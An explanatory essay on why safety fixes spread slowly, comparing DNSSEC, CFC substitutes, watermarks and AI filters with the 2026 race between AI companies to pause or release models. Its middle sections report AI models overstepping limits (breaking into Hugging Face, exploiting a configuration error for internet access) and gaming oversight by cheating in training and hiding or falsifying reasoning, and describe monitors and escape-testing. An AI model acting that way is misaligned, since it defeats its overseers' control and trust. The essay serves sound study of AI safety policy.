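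The safety gain was modest too. Without the cuts, the new training would have raised the score on the hacking tasks by 57 points from Kimi K3's 33.3%, and the cuts reduced that increase by fewer than 10 points. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top. If so, the model probably kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking, which may be one reason the gain was small. General programming skill also helps with finding and exploiting flaws, and Moonshot could hardly remove that skill from a model it sells for programming.

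Someone with enough computing power and the right material could also train the model on what Moonshot left out, though this should take more work than switching off a filter. An attacker might not need to do this, because V4.1-Flash, an open model from Moonshot's rival DeepSeek, solved 85.7% of the same tasks, according to Moonshot.

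## Holding back an AI model until it is safe

A company that isn't sure a new AI model is safe can delay its release or stop training it. This takes no new technology, and outsiders can't misuse a model they can't access. But a delay can cost far more than a filter. Anthropic's filters add roughly 1% to the computing bill, whereas a delay postpones all the income from a model while the company keeps paying for staff and computers.

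Delaying a release also doesn't prevent accidents inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI models still in testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. To prevent such accidents, a company has to restrict how it trains and tests its models, which slows its research.

### What a delay costs

Most of the cost of delaying a model for safety tests comes from rivals not delaying theirs too. For example, a company's new model might be the best available for six months, until rivals catch up, and during that time earn $300 million a month more than a model that only matched its rivals. If the company spends two extra months on safety tests while its rivals keep working, it loses two months of its lead, or $600 million. If its rivals also wait two months, the company still gets its full six-month lead, only later.

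A lead can also help a company stay ahead, because AI companies use their best models to build the next ones. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses an unreleased model "heavily" for programming and generating data.

A company that holds back a model until it is safe can lose customers to a competitor. Something similar happened when Anthropic refused a US Defense Department demand on safety grounds. The Department cut its use of Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). That dispute was about how the military could use the models rather than about a delayed release.

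Investors add to the pressure. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that by September 2026 both companies were preparing stock market listings that could break records. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this fear mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest performance wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

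A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds. The number *e* measures hostility. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two fully hostile teams have capabilities between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose a safety of 0.8, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8, so the team gains 0.008. The cut also makes disaster 0.01 more likely in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. The team is therefore better off cutting safety, and this remains true until both teams are down to 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. The race then ends in disaster half the time.

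With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so the same cut costs a team only 0.002. Safety falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80%. In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose

*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

where *n* is the number of teams, or full safety if this comes to more than 1.

The two teams in the race would each be better off if both chose full safety. Each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would double from 0.25 to 0.5. But each could then gain by cutting its own safety a little, so they face the same prisoner's dilemma as two companies deciding whether to watermark their text.

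The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster when capabilities lie between 0 and 1:

| Teams | Hostility | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility both increase the risk here. So does knowledge, which is the paper's most surprising result. A team that learns it is weak cuts its safety to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but how safe it can afford to be depends on its lead. It chooses a safety of

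lead/*e*,

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 over a fully hostile rival, it chooses 0.3. If it were any more careful, the rival could overtake it by gambling on an even less safe AI, and would prefer that gamble to losing. If hostility is only 0.5, the leader can afford a safety of 0.6.

Risk falls when winning depends more on capability than on cutting corners. If capabilities range from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, two fully hostile teams that know neither team's capability take no risks. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both. When capability matters a great deal and teams know only their own, adding teams can even make the race safer, because a weak team that takes risks is then unlikely to win.

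### How far to trust the model

The percentages depend on assumptions that only partly fit today's AI companies, so they aren't forecasts. The model assumes a single race with one winner, whereas several companies sell competing AI systems and release new ones every few months. A company that finishes second still earns money, which corresponds to lower hostility in the model. At a hostility of 0.2, even five teams choose full safety if none of them knows anything about capabilities.

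The model also relies on the assumption that each gain in safety requires an equal loss in performance. This was not true of training on human feedback, which made AI models both better behaved and more popular. The assumption fits a pause better, because a pause takes time and adds nothing customers can see.

The model may be too optimistic in two other ways. Each team in it knows exactly how safe its AI is, but real developers can be wrong about this. The teams also ignore harm to outsiders and care about a disaster only because they get nothing if one happens. If a disaster would harm the public far more than the company, even the level of safety that suits all the teams could be too low for everyone else.

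### Anthropic's changing promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy for managing catastrophic risks, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Anthropic, 2023). It specified the safeguards required at each level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that if the company couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would stop developing and deploying such models. Anthropic said the policy could require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The original policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly.

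The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still called itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. By then, however, Anthropic had allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent ones.

Anthropic rolled back the pledge in February 2026 with version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a "voluntary framework". The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds regular risk reports, some with external review, and an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic now commits to delaying development mainly when it believes it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*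 (2026) took effect on 8 July and keeps the appendix.

Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace of development. The race model partly supports this argument. When one team leaves a race between five fully hostile teams that know nothing about capabilities, the risk falls only from 80% to 75%. If the team that leaves is more careful than the rest, the risk could rise.

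The new condition also resembles the model's result that a leader can take precautions in proportion to its lead. But the condition gives little protection in a close race, where precautions matter most. If two companies each believe the other is slightly ahead, neither has to wait. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it is in the lead.

### OpenAI's provision for a careless rival

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in its current form in April 2025, has two main thresholds. OpenAI may not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can accept or reject.

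The framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without similar safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and conclude that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

This argument is reasonable for some kinds of misuse. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, refusing to help them protects few people. The argument is much weaker for a model that acts against its developer's intentions. If two companies each have a model that might break out of its test environment, the second model adds a danger of its own, however careless the first company was.

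### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI disclosed the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The Associated Press report *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the pause to July.

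OpenAI's second reason for caution was that it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It said so on 7 August, and it slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

During these weeks OpenAI separated risky experiments from the internet and from one another, and began to expand its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it covers, so a company that spends $1 billion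 on computing for that activity would spend about $200 million more to monitor it.

After the two weeks, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, along with many experiments involving Astra. It said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But on 1 September it announced that it would soon release Astra broadly, at first limiting the strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers.

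Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems that summer, and that both companies paused some evaluations. But in mid-August Anthropic took a different view, saying it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public.

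OpenAI's second pause was broader, halting both training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. At the time, Condon linked the decision to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching federal government websites. OpenAI gave a more specific trigger in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. Its monitors had detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access.

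The company investigated and closed that gap before resuming. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) describes the system OpenAI had in place by November. Research models train without live internet access, and teams of models test the isolated environments by trying to escape from them. OpenAI did not claim that no model could get out, and if one reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work. Another system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and it stops the output if it fails itself.

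### Models that employees don't want to release

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November based on more than two dozen sources. The sources said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the unreleased models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

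A more capable model is better at finding ways to cheat during reinforcement learning, including ways around its safety restrictions. Researchers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they act, but according to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version to satisfy the people checking it. If so, holding a model back for longer would not by itself make it safe, because companies would have to use the time to develop methods they don't yet have.

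Mills does not say what share of employees hold these views, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a journalist. But some senior figures have said similar things in public. Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It added that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It said it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

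One compromise that employees are debating is to keep the strongest models for internal use only. This would keep them away from criminals, but the company's own staff would still use them for programming and research, where a model could do harm on its own. It would also slow the company down less than a real pause, because it could use those models to build the next ones. A company that doesn't release a model is therefore not necessarily showing restraint. In its reply, Anthropic told Axios that "Model 2", which its staff use so heavily, is among many experimental versions that it never intended to release.

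### Will companies wait without an incident?

OpenAI's pauses disprove the simplest version of the race argument, that no company will stop while its rivals continue. OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work twice in three months, although no law required it and Anthropic said it didn't need to do the same. OpenAI also held back a finished version of Astra, GPT-6.1, which needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

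However, the two pauses lasted about three and a half weeks in total, and both followed security failures. An incident changes a company's private incentives as well as its beliefs about the danger. After the Hugging Face break-in, another escape could have damaged OpenAI's own systems, frightened investors before its stock market listing and added to its legal troubles, which by November included a lawsuit from the state of California. The private benefit of pausing, which is part of the adoption condition, had therefore risen sharply. The same company might have refused an equally useful pause a year earlier.

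There are two partial exceptions. OpenAI slowed work on Astra because of what its own tests suggested the model could do, not because Astra had caused harm, although the slowdown came only weeks after the break-in. Anthropic's delay to a training run also seems to have been a precaution, but the company has given few details, so it is hard to tell how much it gave up by delaying.

Neither company has yet stopped for many months while a close rival carried on, which is the situation the race model describes. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again, and the heads of both companies have called for a general slowdown. President Trump has rejected the idea, saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it led China.

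A longer pause would also need an agreed way to decide when to end it. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left the decision to OpenAI, even though it was losing money by waiting. Three days before it resumed, it proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should be required to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI called that standard "aspirational" for AI.

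## What the cases share and where they differ

OpenAI made training on human feedback routine within a few years, but its two pauses in 2026 lasted only a few weeks in total. The same company made both choices, so much of the difference must come from the fixes themselves. The table compares the seven cases on factors that might explain it. The entries for value to a lone adopter are judgements, since hardly anyone has measured it directly.

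| Fix | How well it worked | Who paid | Who gained | Value to a lone adopter | Who had to act | Was failure visible? | What changed adoption | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | Very well for new code | Software companies | Users and the companies | High | One company at a time | Crashes yes, most attacks no | A safe language that could replace C++ | 10 years from Rust's release to parity with C++ in Google's new Android code |
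| DNSSEC | Well against forged addresses, but HTTPS does much of the same job | Domain owners, hosts, resolver operators | Website visitors | Low | Four parties per domain | Attacks rarely, outages always | Discounts and bulk signing in some countries | 7% of domains after 28 years |
| CFC substitutes | Very well | Buyers, mostly a little | Everyone, and makers of substitutes | Low until regulation was likely | A few chemical companies, then every government | Yes, from 1985 | Binding limits and trade restrictions | 22 years from first warning to a ban in richer countries |
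| Carbon and methane cuts | Well for solar and most methane, less than promised for insulation | Emitters, taxpayers, energy customers | Mostly people in other countries | Positive for solar and some leaks, negative for deep cuts | Nearly every business, household and government | Poorly | Cheaper solar and batteries, some national rules | Unfinished 38 years after the Toronto target |
| Text watermarks | Weakly once people edit the text | AI companies | Teachers, readers, platforms | Small or negative | A few large companies and makers of open models | No | EU law | About 3 years from OpenAI's working tool to its EU announcement |
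| Safety training and filters | Well for following instructions, less well against persistent attackers | AI companies | Customers, companies, the public | High for training, modest for filters | One company at a time | Bad answers yes, misuse rarely | Customer demand, company commitments | A few years for training, filters still uneven |
| Holding back a model | Keeps outsiders from misusing it, doesn't make it safe | The company and its investors | The public and rivals | Usually negative, higher after an incident | Every close rival, for a long pause | Break-ins yes, hidden flaws no | Fear of misuse, security incidents | About nine months for the full version of OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, two weeks or less for each of its pauses in 2026 |

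### Who notices the private gain

Rust, HTTPS and human feedback all spread because each was useful to a company that adopted it alone. Many methane repairs should also pay for themselves, yet companies leave them undone. One likely reason is that the gain doesn't reach the person who decides. The manager of a gas field sees the repair bill, while the income from the saved gas may appear in another division's accounts. Google's engineers, by contrast, felt the benefit of Rust in their own work. Vander Stoep reports that in a 2022 survey they already found it easier to review and more likely to be correct. Their managers had reason to care too, because withdrawing a faulty change can delay other teams and lead to new safeguards that slow everyone down.

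A fix that does little for its adopters can also spread if adopting it takes almost no money or effort. According to CircleID (2023), about 60% of .nl domains had DNSSEC by early 2023, apparently because of financial and other incentives, and the Czech, Norwegian and Swedish rates were above 50%. Signing a .nl domain does not protect its owner much better than signing a .com domain. But Dutch hosting companies could sign domains in bulk and receive a discount for each one, so most owners never had to decide whether to sign.

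Technical skill explains less about adoption than one might expect. In Ramil Mastiyev's survey of domains, published by CircleID, 24% of universities and 15.5% of museums used DNSSEC, compared with 11.8% of mid-sized software companies. The groups are small, so their exact order means little, but the software companies were clearly not ahead.

### Few companies, different incentives

The phase-out of CFCs was easier because a handful of companies made most of them. A handful of companies also make the leading AI models, but that did not get text watermarks adopted. Having few companies makes a rule easier to negotiate and enforce, but it doesn't give them a reason to want one. The chemical companies had a reason, because they could sell the replacement and expect higher margins from a rule that bound everybody. AI companies had no such prospect, and each could hope to win users by being the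 one that didn't mark its text.

Rules also drove adoption only among those they covered. OpenAI announced its watermark for the EU alone, while Anthropic extended its own to the rest of the world because of company policy. DNSSEC mandates covered government and infrastructure domains, and most owners of other domains did not adopt it. The Montreal Protocol spread further because its trade restrictions gave countries outside it a reason to join, though some foam makers still cheated.

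HTTPS is the main counterexample to the idea that wide adoption needs a law. Browser makers could do much of what a regulator does because Chrome can warn visitors to any unencrypted site in the world, whereas no company has similar power over methane leaks.

### Visible problems and visible side effects

The ozone hole and the Hugging Face break-in both made a danger hard to ignore, and action followed. But visibility can also discourage people from adopting a fix if its failures are easier to see than its successes. Hardly anyone notices when DNSSEC stops a forged address, but a mistake with its keys can take a country's websites offline. Watermarks have a similar problem, because people who are falsely accused complain.

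The sociologist Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* was first published in 1962, used the term "preventive innovations" for measures that people take now to avoid a possible future harm. Rogers argued that they spread slowly because the reward is delayed and uncertain, and because nothing happens when they succeed. Most of the fixes in the table are preventive. Human feedback is an exception because users see a better answer immediately, and Rust is a partial exception.

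### Costs that fell after commitment

A high initial price is weak evidence that a fix will stay expensive. Companies did much of the work on CFC substitutes after governments agreed to limit CFCs. Anthropic made its filters far cheaper after it began using them, and solar panels became cheap after Germany guaranteed a market for them while they were still expensive.

Commitment doesn't always lower costs, however. The exemptions for methyl bromide left growers with little reason to make the alternatives cheaper. In the American insulation programme, value for money worsened when public funding suddenly increased, according to the government's own evaluation. People also tend to remember the commitments that worked, so costs probably fall less often than the successful examples suggest.

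Nor does a lower cost guarantee adoption. APNIC judges that the tools for DNSSEC have "massively improved", but adoption has continued to inch upwards.

### Real failures and oversold fixes

Low adoption is a failure only if wider adoption would do more good than harm, judged by measured costs and benefits rather than advocates' predictions. By this test, the slow move away from C++ after 2015 was largely a failure. Android's memory vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), and the new code took less time to review. Many companies could have started sooner, though few could have matched Google's investment. Chemical companies also failed by this test when they stopped looking for CFC substitutes for years. Leaving methane leaks unrepaired is another failure where the saved gas would cover the cost of repair, if the estimates are roughly right.

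Missing filters are also a real failure, at least for large companies that host their own models and could run an efficient filter for about 1% more computing. The delay to text watermarks did less harm because the watermarks are easy to remove. Holding back a model can't yet be classified this way, because nobody knows which releases a longer delay would have made safer.

DNSSEC is harder to judge. About 40% of the Cloudflare customers who turned it on for domains bought elsewhere never finished the set-up. DNSSEC protects 7 in every 100 domains. If all owners failed at the same rate, those 7 would come from about 12 attempts, 5 of which failed, and the owners of the other 88 would never have tried. This estimate is rough, because hosting companies sign many domains without asking the owners, but it suggests that difficulty explains only a small part of the shortfall and that most owners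 saw no need for DNSSEC.

Owners who decided against DNSSEC may have been right. APNIC compares HTTPS to the way the internet handles lost data. The internet's designers let links lose data and had the computers at either end notice and repair the loss. Similarly, HTTPS checks a website's identity in the browser instead of securing every step on the way there. This is a good argument for skipping DNSSEC on ordinary websites, but it is weaker for banks and governments, because an attacker who forges their addresses may be able to obtain a genuine certificate. Most of DNSSEC's shortfall therefore looks like the result of overselling, with a real failure among owners who wanted it and gave up, and among those with the most to lose.

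Home insulation is a more even mixture of an oversold fix and a real market failure. OFCE (2026), a French economic research institute, gives three reasons why renovations save less energy than the model behind France's energy labels predicts. The model overstates how much energy draughty homes use before the work, because it ignores that people heat less when heating costs more. It also understates how much renovated homes use afterwards. Both errors make the fix look better than it is. The third reason is that builders do poor work, sometimes because they lack skill and sometimes because customers can't easily check insulation or ventilation. This difficulty in checking is a real market failure, which better inspection could reduce. The study of Illinois homes found that model errors and uneven workmanship mattered about equally.

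The savings that do appear seem to last. DESNZ's *National Energy Efficiency Data Framework (NEED) report* (2026), which uses meter readings collected by the British government, found that gas savings from wall insulation held up for five years. Savings from loft insulation and new boilers were about a tenth lower in the fifth year than in the first.

Even with meter readings, researchers can get the size of the savings wrong. *Effects of thermal insulation on actual residential energy consumption* (Baba Moussa, Pauron and colleagues, 2025) studied owner-occupied houses in France. France's statistics office has since announced better estimates, partly because researchers can now identify more accurately which households had insulated. If a fifth of the homes recorded as insulated had no work done, a true saving of 10% would look like 8%.

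### The trouble with famous failures

DNSSEC and home insulation attract attention because their slow adoption disappointed people. People rarely write the history of a fix that everyone adopts within two years, so anyone looking for lessons will find mostly slow cases.

Studying only the fixes that stalled can make an ordinary feature look like a cause of failure. Suppose 80 of 100 working fixes spread quickly and 20 stall, and half of each group has a split incentive. Fixes with split incentives then stall no more often than fixes without them. But someone who studies only the stalled fixes will find split incentives in 10 of the 20 and may conclude that they are a major obstacle.

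HTTPS, CFC substitutes and human feedback provide some comparison, but they are also famous cases, not a random sample of fixes. Seven cases are also too few to separate the possible causes. CFC substitutes, for example, had concentrated producers, a visible danger, a binding treaty and companies that stood to profit, all at about the same time. The cases can show that a barrier is possible and how it works, but not how common it is.

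The length of a delay also depends on when one starts counting. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* asked in 2020 why a vaccine might take 17 months instead of the 17 years often quoted for medical research. Regulators authorised the first vaccines within a year of scientists identifying the virus, but some of those vaccines used techniques researchers had been developing for decades. Similarly, memory-safe languages took more than half a century to reach Android's low-level code counting from Lisp, but only a few years counting from Rust.

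### How long innovations usually take

Broader studies of diffusion should help show whether the seven cases were unusually slow. Rogers drew on hundreds of these studies, in fields from farming to medicine, and found that innovations tend to spread faster if they offer a clear advantage, fit existing habits, are simple, and allow people to try them and see the results. DNSSEC does badly on nearly all of these points. Rogers also warned of a "pro-innovation bias" among researchers, who tended to study innovations that had spread and to assume that everyone ought to adopt them. They then looked for faults in the people who refused, instead of asking whether the innovation suited those people.

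*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated that countries adopted 15 major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. This is the time until a technology arrives in a country, not until most people there use it.

Records rarely give the date of arrival, so Comin and Hobijn inferred it from the shape of later growth. In simplified form, their approach assumes that

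log(use) = *a* + *bt* + *k* log(*t* − *D*),

where *t* is the number of years since the invention and *D* is the delay before it arrives. The term *bt* is a steady trend. If there is no trend and *k* is 1, use is proportional to *t* − *D*. Between years 30 and 40, use then grows by a third in a country with no delay, but doubles in a country where the technology arrived in year 20. Faster growth at the same date therefore points to a later arrival.

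*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average delay of 41 years. The average was 119 years for steam and motor ships, 56 for solar power, 37 for electric cars, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. Newer technologies generally arrived sooner, and differences between technologies explained more of the variation in delay than differences between countries did.

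These averages are a poor benchmark for safety fixes. Fink and colleagues chose technologies that had spread widely in both rich and poor countries, so their sample is biased toward successes, the opposite of a list of famous failures. A technology that stalled everywhere, as DNSSEC nearly did, could not have been included. The estimates are also imprecise. Only 57% passed the tests for plausibility and precision, even though an estimate could pass while dating a technology's arrival up to ten years before its invention.

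A technology's arrival is also a poor guide to how much people go on to use it. Fink and colleagues found that developing economies used the technologies they had adopted about half as intensively as rich economies did. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito add in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the familiar S-shaped curve no longer fits when one measures how heavily people use a technology and not just how many have it.

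### The 17-year claim in medicine

Medical researchers often write that findings take 17 years to reach practice, usually citing Balas and Boren (2000). *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?* (Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti, 2025) looked at 135 recent articles that cited that paper and found that 77 repeated the 17-year figure.

The 17-year figure is less well supported than its popularity suggests. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on delays in medical research and found that few measured the same thing. Some counted from the start of a drug's development and others from a publication, and only one followed findings into practice. Balas and Boren had reached 17 years by adding the lengths of different stages from separate studies. One stage lasted anywhere from 6 to 13 years, which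 puts the total between 17 and 23 years.

Two other studies also arrived at 17 years, but for different parts of the process. Morris and colleagues suggest that the figures may agree because citation indexes and people's memories don't go back far enough to reveal longer delays. A more recent analysis of Hong Kong research, described in Research Impact Canada's *17 years from research to impact*, found an average of 14 years in health, from 11 for Chinese medicine to 19 for dentistry. The analysis used case studies of research that had made a difference, so it left out findings that never did.

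Some of the delay is also useful, because new treatments need testing. Morris and colleagues report that doctors widely gave the drug lidocaine to heart attack patients as a precaution for 25 years without evidence that it worked. But unnecessary delay lowers the return on research. In a British study of heart research that they cite, the yearly return from better health was 13% if findings took 10 years to reach patients and 6% if they took 25.

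Balas and Boren also made a less famous estimate that is more useful for comparison. Across nine medical procedures, use grew by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year after a landmark study. At that rate, a treatment would take 50/3.2 = 15.6 years to reach half of the patients who should receive it. DNSSEC has gained about 0.25 points a year since its first standard, roughly a thirteenth of the medical rate. Even if the medical figure is several times too high, DNSSEC has been slow. Rust's ten years and the three years for text watermarks would not be unusually long by the medical standard.

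## Which barriers would stall alignment techniques

Alignment researchers usually discuss adoption in terms of the alignment tax. The computer scientist Paul Christiano popularised the term in a 2019 talk, crediting the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Current work in AI alignment*, Christiano (2020) distinguishes an AI that is trying to do what people want from one that is good at doing it. AI may become more competent as it advances, but that won't necessarily make it better aligned.

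*Alignment tax*, an entry on a forum for effective altruists, summarises Christiano's distinction between two ways of dealing with the tax. Researchers can reduce it, by advancing the kinds of AI that are easiest to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. They can also get companies to pay it, by persuading them individually or helping a group of them to agree. Suppose a technique costs a company 10 and is worth 4 to it. If research cuts the cost to 3, the company will adopt the technique without persuasion. If research cuts the cost only to 6, a modest penalty for not adopting the technique could make up the difference of 2.

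### Performance, development and time

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, divided the tax into lost performance, development cost and time to deployment in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Leike measures lost performance by how much extra computing the aligned model needs to match an unaligned one. If it has to write two answers to every question and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts at a tenth of its tasks and one at the rest, it averages 1.3 attempts, so the tax is 30%. (Leike gives 40% for this case, apparently counting all four attempts as extra.)

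Development costs include researchers' time, computing and payments to the people who rate answers. Leike guesses that InstructGPT cost roughly 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of that cost doesn't depend on the model's size, so the same work on a model ten times as expensive would add only 0.5 to 2% to its cost.

The time needed can fall too. OpenAI took about nine months to align GPT-3 with human feedback, but could later produce a fairly good model in three months by reusing code and data. Leike warns that this saving won't last, because once models do work that people struggle to evaluate, developers will need different techniques and have to build the tools for them.

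Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since business customers can easily switch to another company's model. One possible example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely used. But Leike acknowledges that the products differed in other ways.

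### Pressure and inconvenience

A technique can have a low alignment tax and still be inconvenient to adopt. Some alignment researchers therefore use a simple model in which a company adopts a reliable technique when the pressure to use it exceeds the inconvenience. The pressure may come from the company's leaders and employees, or from outside. An inconvenient technique might require developers to write their training code in Haskell, a programming language that prevents many bugs. Haskell could do the job, but almost all machine-learning tools are written for Python, and companies would be very reluctant to rebuild them.

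In this model, a company may not use a good technique because nobody there cares, because people care but find it too inconvenient, or because it would make the company uncompetitive. Earlier cases include all three. Sports brands seem not to care about DNSSEC, while many Cloudflare customers cared enough to turn it on but gave up during set-up. OpenAI feared that watermarks would drive its users to a rival.

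Indifference is probably the least likely barrier at the leading AI companies. Mills reports that employees and researchers who understand what could happen if the strongest models are released fear that executives will choose profits over safety. Their fear suggests that these companies face internal pressure for safety, but that it may not be enough.

### Running costs and delays

Running costs recur with every answer, so they matter most for techniques that check an AI's work as it happens, such as monitoring its reasoning or having a second AI look for mistakes. Companies will apparently accept quite high running costs if the danger is to themselves. OpenAI's new monitoring adds 20% to its computing, twice the overhead Leike thought might be prohibitive, but it seems to cover mainly OpenAI's own research, where no customer compares prices. Anthropic's early filters were also expensive,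 but they applied to customers' requests.

How much a developer loses by delaying a release depends on how close its rivals are. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 (dates from Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*), and the two models scored about the same on an index of AI capability. If Anthropic had spent 64 more days on safety tests and Moonshot had kept to its schedule, Fable 5.1 would have gone on sale the day anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

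A cheap change to training is much easier to adopt than a method that slows every release. Suppose a company releases 12 models in three years. A training change that costs $20 million to develop and $2 million to apply to each model costs $44 million in total. A safety review that costs nothing to develop but adds two weeks to each release causes about six months of delay in total. If each month of lead over rivals is worth $300 million, as in the earlier example, that delay costs $1.8 billion.

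The training change is also more likely to last, because removing it takes effort once it is part of the company's standard process. Managers can skip the review at any release, and will be most tempted to do so when a rival is about to launch.

Training on human feedback is similar to a cheap change in training. The safety documentation that OpenAI wants developers to complete before continuing frontier reinforcement learning runs is more like a review, and would delay those runs. It would cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. Developers could probably reuse much of it in later runs, so the delay should shrink with practice unless each new model raises new problems.

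### New training methods and skills

Some alignment techniques would replace much of how companies now train AI. Scientist AI, for example, is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions, stating how uncertain it is, but doesn't pursue goals of its own. Developers would have to train it from scratch by a different method. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) expect such systems to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a strong reason not to switch.

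The code, data and expertise built around current methods are an installed base, like the C++ in Android. Google could introduce Rust one component at a time, but a company can't easily use a new method to retrain just a tenth of a neural network. It might still be able to switch gradually by using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for an ordinary AI. Companies also train new models far more often than most organisations replace old software, so they have more opportunities to change methods.

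A technique may also need skills that a company doesn't have. Frontier developers are good at running huge training jobs and raising money, but they may be worse at organising large numbers of human experts, or at giving independent testers enough authority to hold up a release. Trouble organising people would be a problem for iterated amplification, in which people break a hard task into parts that weaker AIs can do, and developers train a stronger AI on the results. Dung and Mai know of no leading system trained this way, which they attribute to the very high cost of having people divide up every task.

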